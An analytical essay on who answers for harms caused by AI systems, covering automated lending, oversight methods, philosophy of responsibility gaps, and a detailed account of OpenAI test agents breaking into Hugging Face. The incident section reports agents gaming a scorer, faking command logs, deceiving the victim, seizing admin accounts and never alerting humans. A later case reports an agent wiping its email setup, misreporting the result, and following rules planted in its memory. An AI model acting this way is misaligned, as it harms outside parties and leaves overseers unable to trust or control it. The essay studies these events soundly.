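Honesty fell furthest where participants did not have to spell out the lie. This fits Wiener's suggestion, but the last figure depends on a strict definition of honesty. Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they set the dial to full accuracy, so moving it a single notch counted as partial cheating. Some participants may have seen that as a compromise rather than a lie. Between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this group set the dial to full profit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence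 can increase dishonest behavior*.

When participants could write instructions in ordinary language, they did not ask machines to cheat on the die rolls significantly more often than they asked other people. The vagueness of an instruction seems to matter more than whether it goes to a machine. A bank's directors could similarly get software to refuse couriers by telling it to maximise returns, without ever telling it to refuse them.

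GPT-4 carried out 93% of fully dishonest requests in the die task, while human agents carried out 42%, although the humans would have earned a bonus for complying. In a similar game about tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. An explicit ban on cheating in the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the result suggests that a bank that replaces its officers loses some people who would have refused to carry out an unfair policy.

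People who pass a decision to a machine may feel less guilty about it, but others may still hold them responsible. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), observers blamed the human more than the AI for a bank hack, regardless of which one had given the order.

### What makes the handover hard to reverse

Suppose the bank discovers that its software has been treating couriers unfairly and wants people to make the lending decisions again. If each officer can interview 12 applicants a day, the bank would need more than 400 officers to handle 5,000 daily applications. It has three, and they have seen only exceptions for years. The bank could lend less while it trained more staff, but customers would be used to getting an answer within seconds, and its competitors would still provide one.

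Officers may also have lost the skill to judge an application without help. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does, the less practice its operators get for the rare moment when they must take over. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a trade with AI may never acquire the skills. New officers would have to learn from colleagues who still had them, and there may be no such colleagues left.

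Mistakes also become harder to detect. When officers and software both judged each applicant, the bank could compare their decisions, but it loses that check once only the software decides. If developers then train the next version on the officers' hasty approvals, they will be training it to repeat the earlier version's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this feedback loop.

Companies are usually under pressure to remove more checks. At Anthropic, human review of code became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in this position can slow the machine down, hire more reviewers or review less, and only reviewing less avoids delay and extra expense in the short term.

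### What effective oversight would need

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It sets out four requirements for keeping control, which the bank can fail to meet in different ways.

The lender's directors must be able to set goals and change them, for instance to lend more to small firms. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which fails if monthly totals are too coarse to show that couriers are being refused loans. They need enough different responses to deal with whatever goes wrong, so an off switch that stops all lending is not enough. And the parts of the organisation must work toward the same goals, which they won't if the directors want fair lending but the software optimises for profit.

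Chin and colleagues point out that systems far weaker than a superintelligence can cause a loss of control. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The directors may firmly control the bank's total lending while nobody controls what happens to the courier. The definition is broad enough to cover a badly run office with no computers, so it is more useful for finding the weak point in an organisation than for estimating how dangerous AI is.

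Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. The agent saves her little time if she approves each email, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she may discover too late that it has been revealing confidential work. They propose that she set in advance the rules and values the agent must follow and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she would inspect its records and the reasons it gave, and revise the rules.

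The bank's head of lending could do the same. She could forbid the software to use postcodes, have it refer every case in which two records of income disagree, and stop it if refusals in any trade suddenly doubled. She would have time to think about each rule, while her staff do not have time to think about each application. Baum and colleagues would hold her answerable for the results even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

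She might still leave out a rule, the engineers might implement one badly, the software might break one, or the inspectors might miss the breach. Anticipatory oversight also needs people who know the work, since somebody who has never decided a loan is unlikely to foresee how software will get one wrong. Inspectors who read hundreds of records can tire just as approvers do. Baum and colleagues discuss the risk that the method gives people only an illusion of control. They regard the method as an addition to live supervision, which the stopping conditions trigger when it is needed.

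Mitchell and colleagues focus on the supervisor's attention. They want developers to build in pauses at important points and displays that help a person catch up with what an agent has done. Employers would rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. At the bank, officers could decide one application in 50 from the full file before seeing the software's answer. This would counter anchoring and restore the comparison between human and machine decisions. At 5,000 applications a day, it would require 100 interviews, or the work of eight or nine officers, so the bank would give up part of its savings.

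The bank could also plant errors to test whether an officer's approval has any effect. If it hid 20 faulty recommendations among her cases each month and she caught 18, her approval would clearly have an effect, even if she followed the software's advice 99% of the time. If she caught two, the bank would need to find out whether she lacked information, time or skill.

More time and training will not help if the software is so much better than the officers that they can no longer tell when it is wrong. Douer and Meyer think institutions will then have to choose between removing the person and limiting the machine. They warn that if institutions compromise by letting systems keep improving while a person stays in place to satisfy a regulation, that person could have no real influence on the outcome.

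## Who decided what when AI agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, but people had trained the agents, set the test, chosen the safeguards and seen early warnings, so both people and machines made decisions that led to the attack.

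Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research.

### The sequence of choices

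The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block such work. It launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some enough computing budget to run for days. It intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

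About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | OpenAI trains the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents | OpenAI staff |
| May | During training, agents start leaving one another messages in a shared software store, and some reach the internet without permission | Agents |
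| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI staff |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff take the store offline, fix the flaws they know about and restart the tests | OpenAI staff |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | Agents |
| 10–13 July | Agents find leaked passwords for Hugging Face and break in | Agents |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | Hugging Face staff |
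| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | Hugging Face staff |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the tests, discovers its link to the attack and informs Hugging Face | OpenAI staff |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | OpenAI staff |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | OpenAI staff |
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its other training | OpenAI staff |

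### What the agents chose

On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a message asking other agents for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on the message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents acted as managers. One sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It also had other agents find recruits for experiments that could make the recruits fail their own tasks.

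The agent that started the board also noticed a dataset on Hugging Face that might be useful, and asked whether anyone had a way in. A day later, another agent found working credentials on the internet. Early on 11 July, that agent got private data out of a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others dropped their own projects to join in. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. No single agent planned the whole attack, so the problem of many hands applies to the agents too.

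Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulating a real person. But Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

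The attack was the agents' own decision in the minimal sense, because nobody ordered it and they pursued their goal for days, working around obstacles. But individual agents may have had less choice. In a sample of 100 that joined during the busiest hour, 25 gave an assignment from another agent, or a division of labour, as a reason. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, and some of them may have mistaken a peer's message for a legitimate instruction.

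### Why they did it

OpenAI says the agents cheated on the test by looking for solutions online. Hugging Face's investigators also think the agents were looking for solutions and related material, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion, that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce correct flags without attacking their assigned programs. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for how they had obtained the flag. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag, without breaking into Hugging Face.

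In the sample of 100 agents, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary and did not have time to check these classifications carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

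According to both reports, the agents were trying to pass a test. Neither gives any sign that they aimed to replace people or to damage Hugging Face for its own sake. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, 66 of the 100 agents also showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared computing resources. This fits the argument that power helps with almost any goal, even passing a test.

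The agents also faked records of the commands they ran in at least 7% of the transcripts. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said they aimed to fool the automatic scorer, and they seldom reasoned about hiding from people. But they sometimes deceived Hugging Face, for instance by labelling a malicious change to its code as temporary diagnostics.

### How far the agents depended on people

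The agents ran programs on other companies' machines, but their models ran on OpenAI's computers. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main organisers, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them but do not know which one. The attack then faded. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day, some of them waited for access to return.

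An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were behind the attack until a week after it ended. Meanwhile, agents in its tests had gained administrator control over parts of its research systems. OpenAI's staff regained control and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The incident is strong evidence that machines can choose harmful acts nobody ordered, but it does not show that they could keep going once people tried to stop them.

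### What people at OpenAI chose

Several human choices made the attack possible or more likely, beginning with training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI later found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Staff had designed the tasks and the scoring, though nobody had intended to encourage cheating. They had also focused their monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding agents rather than on research runs. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

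The test also pushed agents towards cheating. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join the board.

OpenAI's choice of safeguards seems to have mattered even more. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, running models with the instructions and software from its coding product could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. Outsiders have not confirmed this figure, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. If the figure is roughly right, people could have made the attack much less likely without training a different model, but the test would have been less useful for finding out what the models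 could do at their most dangerous.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but the company had failed to act on several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, on-call staff linked suspicious activity on the research network to agents using the shared store as a message board, but let the test continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store.

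Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out started running on or after 7 July. The decision to restart the tests that day therefore mattered more. Staff knew by then that agents in this test could take over shared software, although OpenAI's report does not suggest that they expected an attack on another company. According to the report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, so what the on-call staff had learned in June had apparently not reached them.

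In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to run them in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. IBTimes UK reports the allegation that OpenAI detected the agent within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these claims. If the allegation about the September escape is true, faster detection did not lead to an equally fast human decision.

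Anthropic had reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, with agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Whom OpenAI told, and when

Hugging Face cofounder Thomas Wolf recalled in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* that the company's security team first noticed many simultaneous attacks, some of them clumsy. He said the agents stole no critical data. The day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

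On 20 July, while investigating what seemed to be a separate problem, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that its agents had obtained. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, and this was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI told the public the next day. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so OpenAI probably could not have kept its role secret for long.

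OpenAI was much slower to report another incident, in which the victim apparently didn't know about the breach. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses documents released in November, reports that the agent got in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August but did not email the Australian government until 10 September. There were further delays inside the government before the public heard about it.

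OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and that it learned of the breach only in August. If so, nobody there could have decided in June or July to keep quiet about it, although people had decided how closely to monitor the agent. OpenAI knew by 12 August and could have told the government then. Checking the facts may have taken some of the next four weeks, but people, not the agent, decided when to send the email.

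White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the breach at a parliamentary hearing in October. OpenAI and Anthropic also acknowledged to parliament that reporting such breaches was voluntary, and said they would welcome a law requiring it. In November, the Australian government agreed to introduce one, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

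## Whether people answer for what an autonomous system does

Most people would hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, although nobody at the company chose it. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can be to blame for an act a machine chose. If they are right, people will be to blame for less as they hand more decisions to machines.

### Why people seem to be responsible today

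People build AI systems and decide what to train them for. They give the systems tasks and access to networks, tools and money. They keep the profits, and they can still shut the systems down. All of this applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The claim that people are primarily responsible for what AI systems do is strongest when it rests on all of these facts.

The philosopher Richard De George went further. According to Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, De George wrote in 2003 that only the people who build, program, run, own or manage computer systems can be morally responsible for the results. Saying that people are "primarily" responsible is easier to defend than saying that "only" people are, because it leaves open whether a machine might one day bear some of the responsibility.

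The facts support different kinds of responsibility. People who build a system and connect it to the internet are causally responsible for what it does there. Profiting from the system is a reason to pay for the damage, though an investor who had never heard of the test is hardly to blame for it. Anyone who can shut a system down has a duty to prevent further harm. These facts are not enough to establish blame.

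### Control and knowledge

Blame normally requires control and knowledge, although it can be enough that a person should have known what might follow. Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004) how people meet these conditions with ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes in the manual what the machine will do, so an operator who follows the manual can predict the results and takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

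Sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, although radio signals take 20 minutes to reach it. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. This isn't a responsibility gap, because there is no reason to think anyone ought to be responsible.

People can be to blame without foreseeing every detail. The haulage manager could not have foreseen the cyclist, but she knew that worn brake pads can fail, which is enough to blame her. Much of the dispute about AI is over how precisely people must foresee a machine's behaviour to be to blame for it.

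### The argument from learning machines

Matthias argues that learning machines no longer behave as a manual describes. Software that controls the lifts in an office tower can learn the building's traffic by trial and error. During a conference it might learn to keep idle lifts on the conference floor, and afterwards it would have to learn something else. It can't do this without making mistakes. It might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the software would learn in that building. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child.

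Matthias argues that it is just to hold somebody responsible for a machine's action only if she had enough control over it, and that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machines. He concludes that it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible for what they do. He thinks that society cannot realistically give up these machines, so morality and law have to find some other way to deal with the harm.

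Whether the second premise is true depends on how we describe the harm. The manufacturer could predict that learning lifts would sometimes leave people waiting, even though it could not predict that this executive would be stuck on this day. Matthias answers that a known error rate is no guarantee against errors. However, blame does not require certainty. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even though she didn't know which child she would hit, or whether she would hit one at all. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning buyers.

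The argument also applies to AI agents that have stopped learning by the time customers use them, since nobody wrote their behaviour line by line. But it is weaker when developers have seen warnings. OpenAI's staff had seen warnings before the attack, so they had more reason to expect trouble than the lift manufacturer did.

### A weapon that kills surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a much worse case. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

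1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if, typically, nobody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't bear it unless they were negligent, because they neither controlled nor predicted the weapon's choice.
3. The commanding officer can't bear it, because the weapon chose its own target.
4. The weapon can't bear it, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
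5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that killing people without anyone taking responsibility for the decision disrespects them, because it treats them like vermin. He adds that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that war will always include some accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that make it normal for nobody to be responsible.

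Sparrow supports the claim about programmers by comparing them to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison is imperfect because grown children can take the blame themselves. The owner of a dangerous dog might be a closer comparison, since he can be to blame for letting it loose even though he didn't choose whom it bit.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow replies that shells don't choose their targets, and that the more a weapon really does, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice.

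Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control completely but too young to bear full responsibility. Many people would blame a commander severely for sending ten-year-olds into battle, whatever they did there. Sparrow could answer that these people blame the commander for sending the children, not for a particular massacre the children commit.

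The same distinction applies to his conclusion. If using such a weapon is wrong, an officer who knows this and uses it anyway is to blame for using it. The gap would then concern only the killing of those particular soldiers.

### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

Tracing is meant to close the rest of the gap. On this view, the officer is to blame for the killings because he freely launched the weapon, could foresee that it might kill people who were surrendering, and lacked a good enough reason to take that risk. If any of these conditions is missing, he is less to blame or not to blame at all.

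The attack can reasonably be traced to OpenAI's decision to restart the tests. Even if staff did not expect an attack on another company, they knew that agents had broken out of their limits, and such agents may well harm outsiders. Staff arguably foresaw enough that some blame seems fair, though less than for someone who had ordered the attack, and less for leaders whom the warnings had not reached.

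Tracing can also lead back to a choice that was right. Suppose a hospital's software misses one tumour in 1,000 scans while its doctors miss three, and the hospital has tested it carefully. When the software misses a tumour, the patient is seriously harmed, but the hospital made a good decision. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps, because they think the harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others. They ask instead whether the machine's risk is morally acceptable, and they recast the problem as a gap in control.

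This is convincing for the hospital but harder to accept for the soldiers, whose families might not be satisfied to hear that autonomous aircraft kill fewer prisoners than human pilots do. The act looks like a murder, which requires a murderer. But if the aircraft cannot be a murderer, the deaths may be more like those from a defective bomb, for which somebody may or may not be at fault.

### Whether a gap is itself a human choice

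Johnson objects that Matthias and Sparrow treat uncontrollable machines as inevitable. Engineers, funders, regulators and buyers all influence which of many possible directions technology takes. She cites a 2012 American defence report that favoured building robots that support human decisions over building more independent ones. Machines for which nobody is responsible will exist only if people build and accept them.

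She also separates two decisions that proponents of the gap argument treat as one. People can decide to use a machine that nobody can fully understand or control without also deciding that nobody has to account for what it does. A city could allow driverless cars and still require the manufacturer to explain every crash and face the consequences. Johnson worries that talk of an inevitable gap could make people comfortable without such rules.

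Her reply works better for answerability than for blame. A city can create a duty to explain a crash, but it can't make it true that an engineer could have prevented it. Human choices could also gradually produce a responsibility gap that nobody chose, for example if thousands of firms each bought a slightly less controllable system.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) offers a way to find a responsible party even then. Under its definition, someone is responsible for a bad outcome if they could have prevented it no matter what others did afterwards. Suppose factories A, B and C each decide in turn whether to dump 20 kg of a pollutant into a river, knowing what the earlier ones did, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish.

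| What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Only C dumps | C, because it could have saved the fish |
| A does not dump, but B does | Nobody for the dead fish, but B for the fact that nobody is |
| A dumps | Nobody for the dead fish and nobody for that gap, but A for this second gap |

In the last row, A is not responsible for the deaths, even though its waste kills the fish, because it could not have guaranteed that they would live. B or C might have dumped anyway. But A could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible if the fish died, either for the deaths or for the gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that in a sequence of this kind, with any number of parties who each act once, somebody is always responsible at some level.

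A company that builds a dangerous system and says its rivals would have built it anyway resembles factory A. It may be right that it could not have prevented the outcome, but it may still be responsible. The comparison is limited because AI companies act repeatedly and often at the same time. When the factories decide simultaneously, there are more outcomes for which nobody is responsible. The definition also ignores whether anyone at factory A knew the waste was poisonous, so the parties it identifies could have made a difference but are not necessarily to blame.

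### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers are less worried about responsibility gaps. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes those who doubt that the gaps exist from those who accept them without much concern. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates one. People have adapted their ideas of responsibility before, for instance to companies, but they can also adapt them unfairly, by blaming whoever is easiest to blame.

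Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but argues that these need not be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that isn't a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. If a responsibility gap means that somebody ought to be responsible and nobody is, Champagne is right that something has gone wrong.

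Having nobody to blame might still be worth accepting. Suppose driverless cars reduced a country's road deaths from 1,000 a year to 200, but nobody was to blame for those 200. Few people would choose the extra 800 deaths to have drivers to blame. Sparrow could consistently accept this trade-off for cars and reject it for weapons, because his argument depends on what soldiers owe to the people they kill.

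*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will fail one of them whatever she does, and letting a machine choose could spare her the guilt. But people who feel no guilt about a decision may make it too easily or stop asking whether a second ventilator was available.

### Answering without being at fault

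The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has argued that people can take responsibility voluntarily. A company's chief executive might say that the system was hers and that she will explain what happened and put it right, even if she could not have prevented the harm. She then accepts duties she might not otherwise have had, and the victims have somebody to turn to. This can make her answerable, but it doesn't make her blameworthy for harm she couldn't control. Because taking responsibility in this way is voluntary, the most careless companies may be the least willing to do it.

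Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, hold that the research leader is answerable for what her AI agent does, whether or not she volunteers to be. Suppose the agent exposes a colleague's confidential draft in a way that nothing in its earlier behaviour had suggested. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid, so on his view she would not be answerable for the leak. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, and that this is enough for the colleague to demand an explanation from her.

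She might justify what happened by showing that nothing went wrong, or excuse it by admitting that her rules had a gap but showing that she could not reasonably have noticed it. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

Blame and answerability therefore don't always occur together. Philosophers distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap, and the bank with the automated loan software could have any one of them without the others.

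| What is missing | How it could happen at the bank |
|---|---|
| Somebody to blame | The staff tested the software well, and it fails in a way they could not have foreseen. They can still explain what they did. |
| An explanation for the person harmed | The head of lending was plainly careless, but nobody can tell the courier why the software refused him. |
| An account to the public | The bank explains the refusal to the courier but keeps its error rates from parliament as a trade secret. |
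| Somebody with the duty to prevent the next harm | An inquiry blames a manager who has left, and nobody takes over her checks. |

This is why a single response rarely closes every responsibility gap. Punishing the manager would not explain the refusal to the courier, and an explanation would not protect the next applicant.

Sometimes a person is responsible but nobody knows who. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible for a failure. Better records can solve that problem, but they don't help when nobody had control over what the system did.

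### The person who happens to be nearest

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The blame harms that person but protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

Sparrow describes a pilot who could end up in this position. Software interprets the radar data and shows him icons marked as friend or foe, and he has seconds to act on them. If the software marks a friendly aircraft as an enemy and he shoots it down, he made the final decision, but he had no way to check the information he based it on. Sparrow sees a similar injustice in simply declaring the commanding officer responsible for an autonomous weapon. Somebody would then answer for the deaths, but the officer might be punished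 for something he could not control.

The loan officer who has two minutes for each application is just as exposed to blame. Her name is on the file because she approved the decision, while the directors who set the time limit are harder to find in the records. Tracing the decision back would lead to them, but a quick search for the last person involved would stop at her. The experiment on the bank hack suggests that observers may be inclined to stop there too.

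An operator who works with a machine is still partly to blame if the software flags an application as doubtful and she approves it without looking. A fair inquiry would establish whether she had the knowledge, time and skill to assess the application and the power to reject it, and then who had set those conditions.

People who agree to take responsibility can also become "moral crumple zones", blamed for decisions they had little control over. A bank could make its officers sign a statement accepting responsibility for every decision its software makes. If they would lose their jobs for refusing, their signatures would be little evidence of who controlled those decisions.

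### Those born into dependence

A handover of decisions to machines could outlast the people who began it. Suppose a country lets AI systems run its food supply. The first generation still has planners who could do the work, and has heard warnings that the change might become irreversible. In the second, a few retired planners could still train successors, but returning to human planning would cause ten years of shortages. By the third, nobody knows how to feed a city without the systems, and switching them off would cause a famine.

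Members of the first generation who understood the risk and had the power to avoid it can be to blame for the dependence, even if they didn't foresee the details. It is enough that they knew their grandchildren might be unable to reverse the decision and had no good reason to impose that on them. The minister who closed the planning offices is more to blame than a shopper who bought cheaper bread, but she may have been justified, for example if the systems were the only way to prevent a famine in her own time.

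She could not excuse herself by saying that the next generation would have done it anyway. If the three factories are three generations and dumping is an irreversible handover, the first generation is in factory A's position. It could have refused, and so ensured that someone later had a real choice to answer for.

The second generation could have ended the dependence, but only by putting their children through ten years of shortages. It would be harsh to blame them for not doing so when the dependence had so far done no harm. They could be to blame for failures that were easier to avoid, such as closing the last school that taught planning, or for handing over the courts as well.

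People in the third generation have never had any control over the dependence. They may understand their situation perfectly, but knowledge alone is not enough for blame. Tracing doesn't establish blame either, because no earlier decision in their own lives led to the outcome. Even the strict answerability that Baum and colleagues propose requires an earlier chance to take precautions, which the third generation never had for this dependence.

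If autonomous systems let a town go hungry, people who died long ago may be to blame. They cannot explain their decision, apologise or help the town. A state or company might outlive them and answer in their place, but only if it still has people who can act for it.

The third generation still has whatever duties it can carry out. If people can inspect the systems, store grain or relearn how to plan one district's supply, they should, and they can be at fault if they don't. Anyone who profits from the arrangement may owe the hungry town help even without being at fault. People could also volunteer to record what the systems do and to speak for those the systems harm. If they can't change anything, they have no duty to do so, though they can still say that the first generation wronged them.

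By then, the claim that people are primarily responsible would be false of everyone alive, at least when it comes to blame for the dependence. Even a fairly simple system could end people's responsibility if they could not survive without it, though they would remain responsible for a brilliant one that they could safely switch off or replace. The first generation could prevent this by continuing to train human planners and letting them run one district each year, even if the machines did it better.

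## How responsibility divides among many people and institutions

The minister who closed the planning offices is easy to identify, because she made the decision herself. Most decisions about AI pass through several organisations, and if harm results, each can point to another that could have prevented it. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about government officials, but a single AI agent can raise the same problem.

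### Five parties and a lost email setup

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave AI agents email accounts, memory and control of their own virtual computers, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. One researcher gave a colleague's agent, Ash, a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. When Ash let slip that there was a secret, she asked it to delete the email.

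Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. She kept pressing, and it eventually offered the "nuclear" option of resetting the whole account, which she approved twice. Ash then wiped the email setup on its own computer, and its owner had to reinstall that setup. Ash claimed that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

The damage was slight, but an agent with access to a company's records could do much more damage in the same way. The table adds a regulator to the parties that Shapira and colleagues discuss, and gives each a plausible defence.

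| Party | Its part in the loss | What it could say in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained a model that gave way to a persistent stranger | It did not choose what the model could control |
| Tool maker | Wrote the software that lets a model run commands | Whoever installs the software chooses the permissions |
| Deployer (the owner and the lab) | Gave the agent unrestricted access but no tool for deleting one email | Nobody asked the owner before the reset |
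| User | Asked for the reset and confirmed it | The agent suggested it and could have refused |
| Regulator | Had set no standard for whose orders an agent should follow | Agents of this kind were new |

Shapira and colleagues leave open who was at fault. They ask whether it might be the tool maker, for giving Ash unrestricted access to its computer, but they also report that the lab chose those permissions for the project, which shifts some of the fault to the deployer. The regulator has a fairly good defence, because the American standards agency NIST announced its work on the identity and authorisation of agents only in February 2026, at about the time of the experiment.

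Each defence is partly true, but together they don't clear everybody. If the user had been a real stranger, she would be to blame for pushing somebody else's agent into a drastic step. The owner could also be to blame for letting strangers give it orders. A court may have to divide the cost of the damage into shares that add up to 100%, but blame has no fixed total. For example, two burglars who steal a safe together are not each half as guilty as one who steals it alone.

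The chain of responsibility becomes longer when agents deal with one another. In another test, a stranger planted a link to a set of rules in an agent's memory and could still edit the rules from outside. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. An agent could therefore follow the rules of someone whom neither it nor its owner has ever dealt with.

### The degree of responsibility

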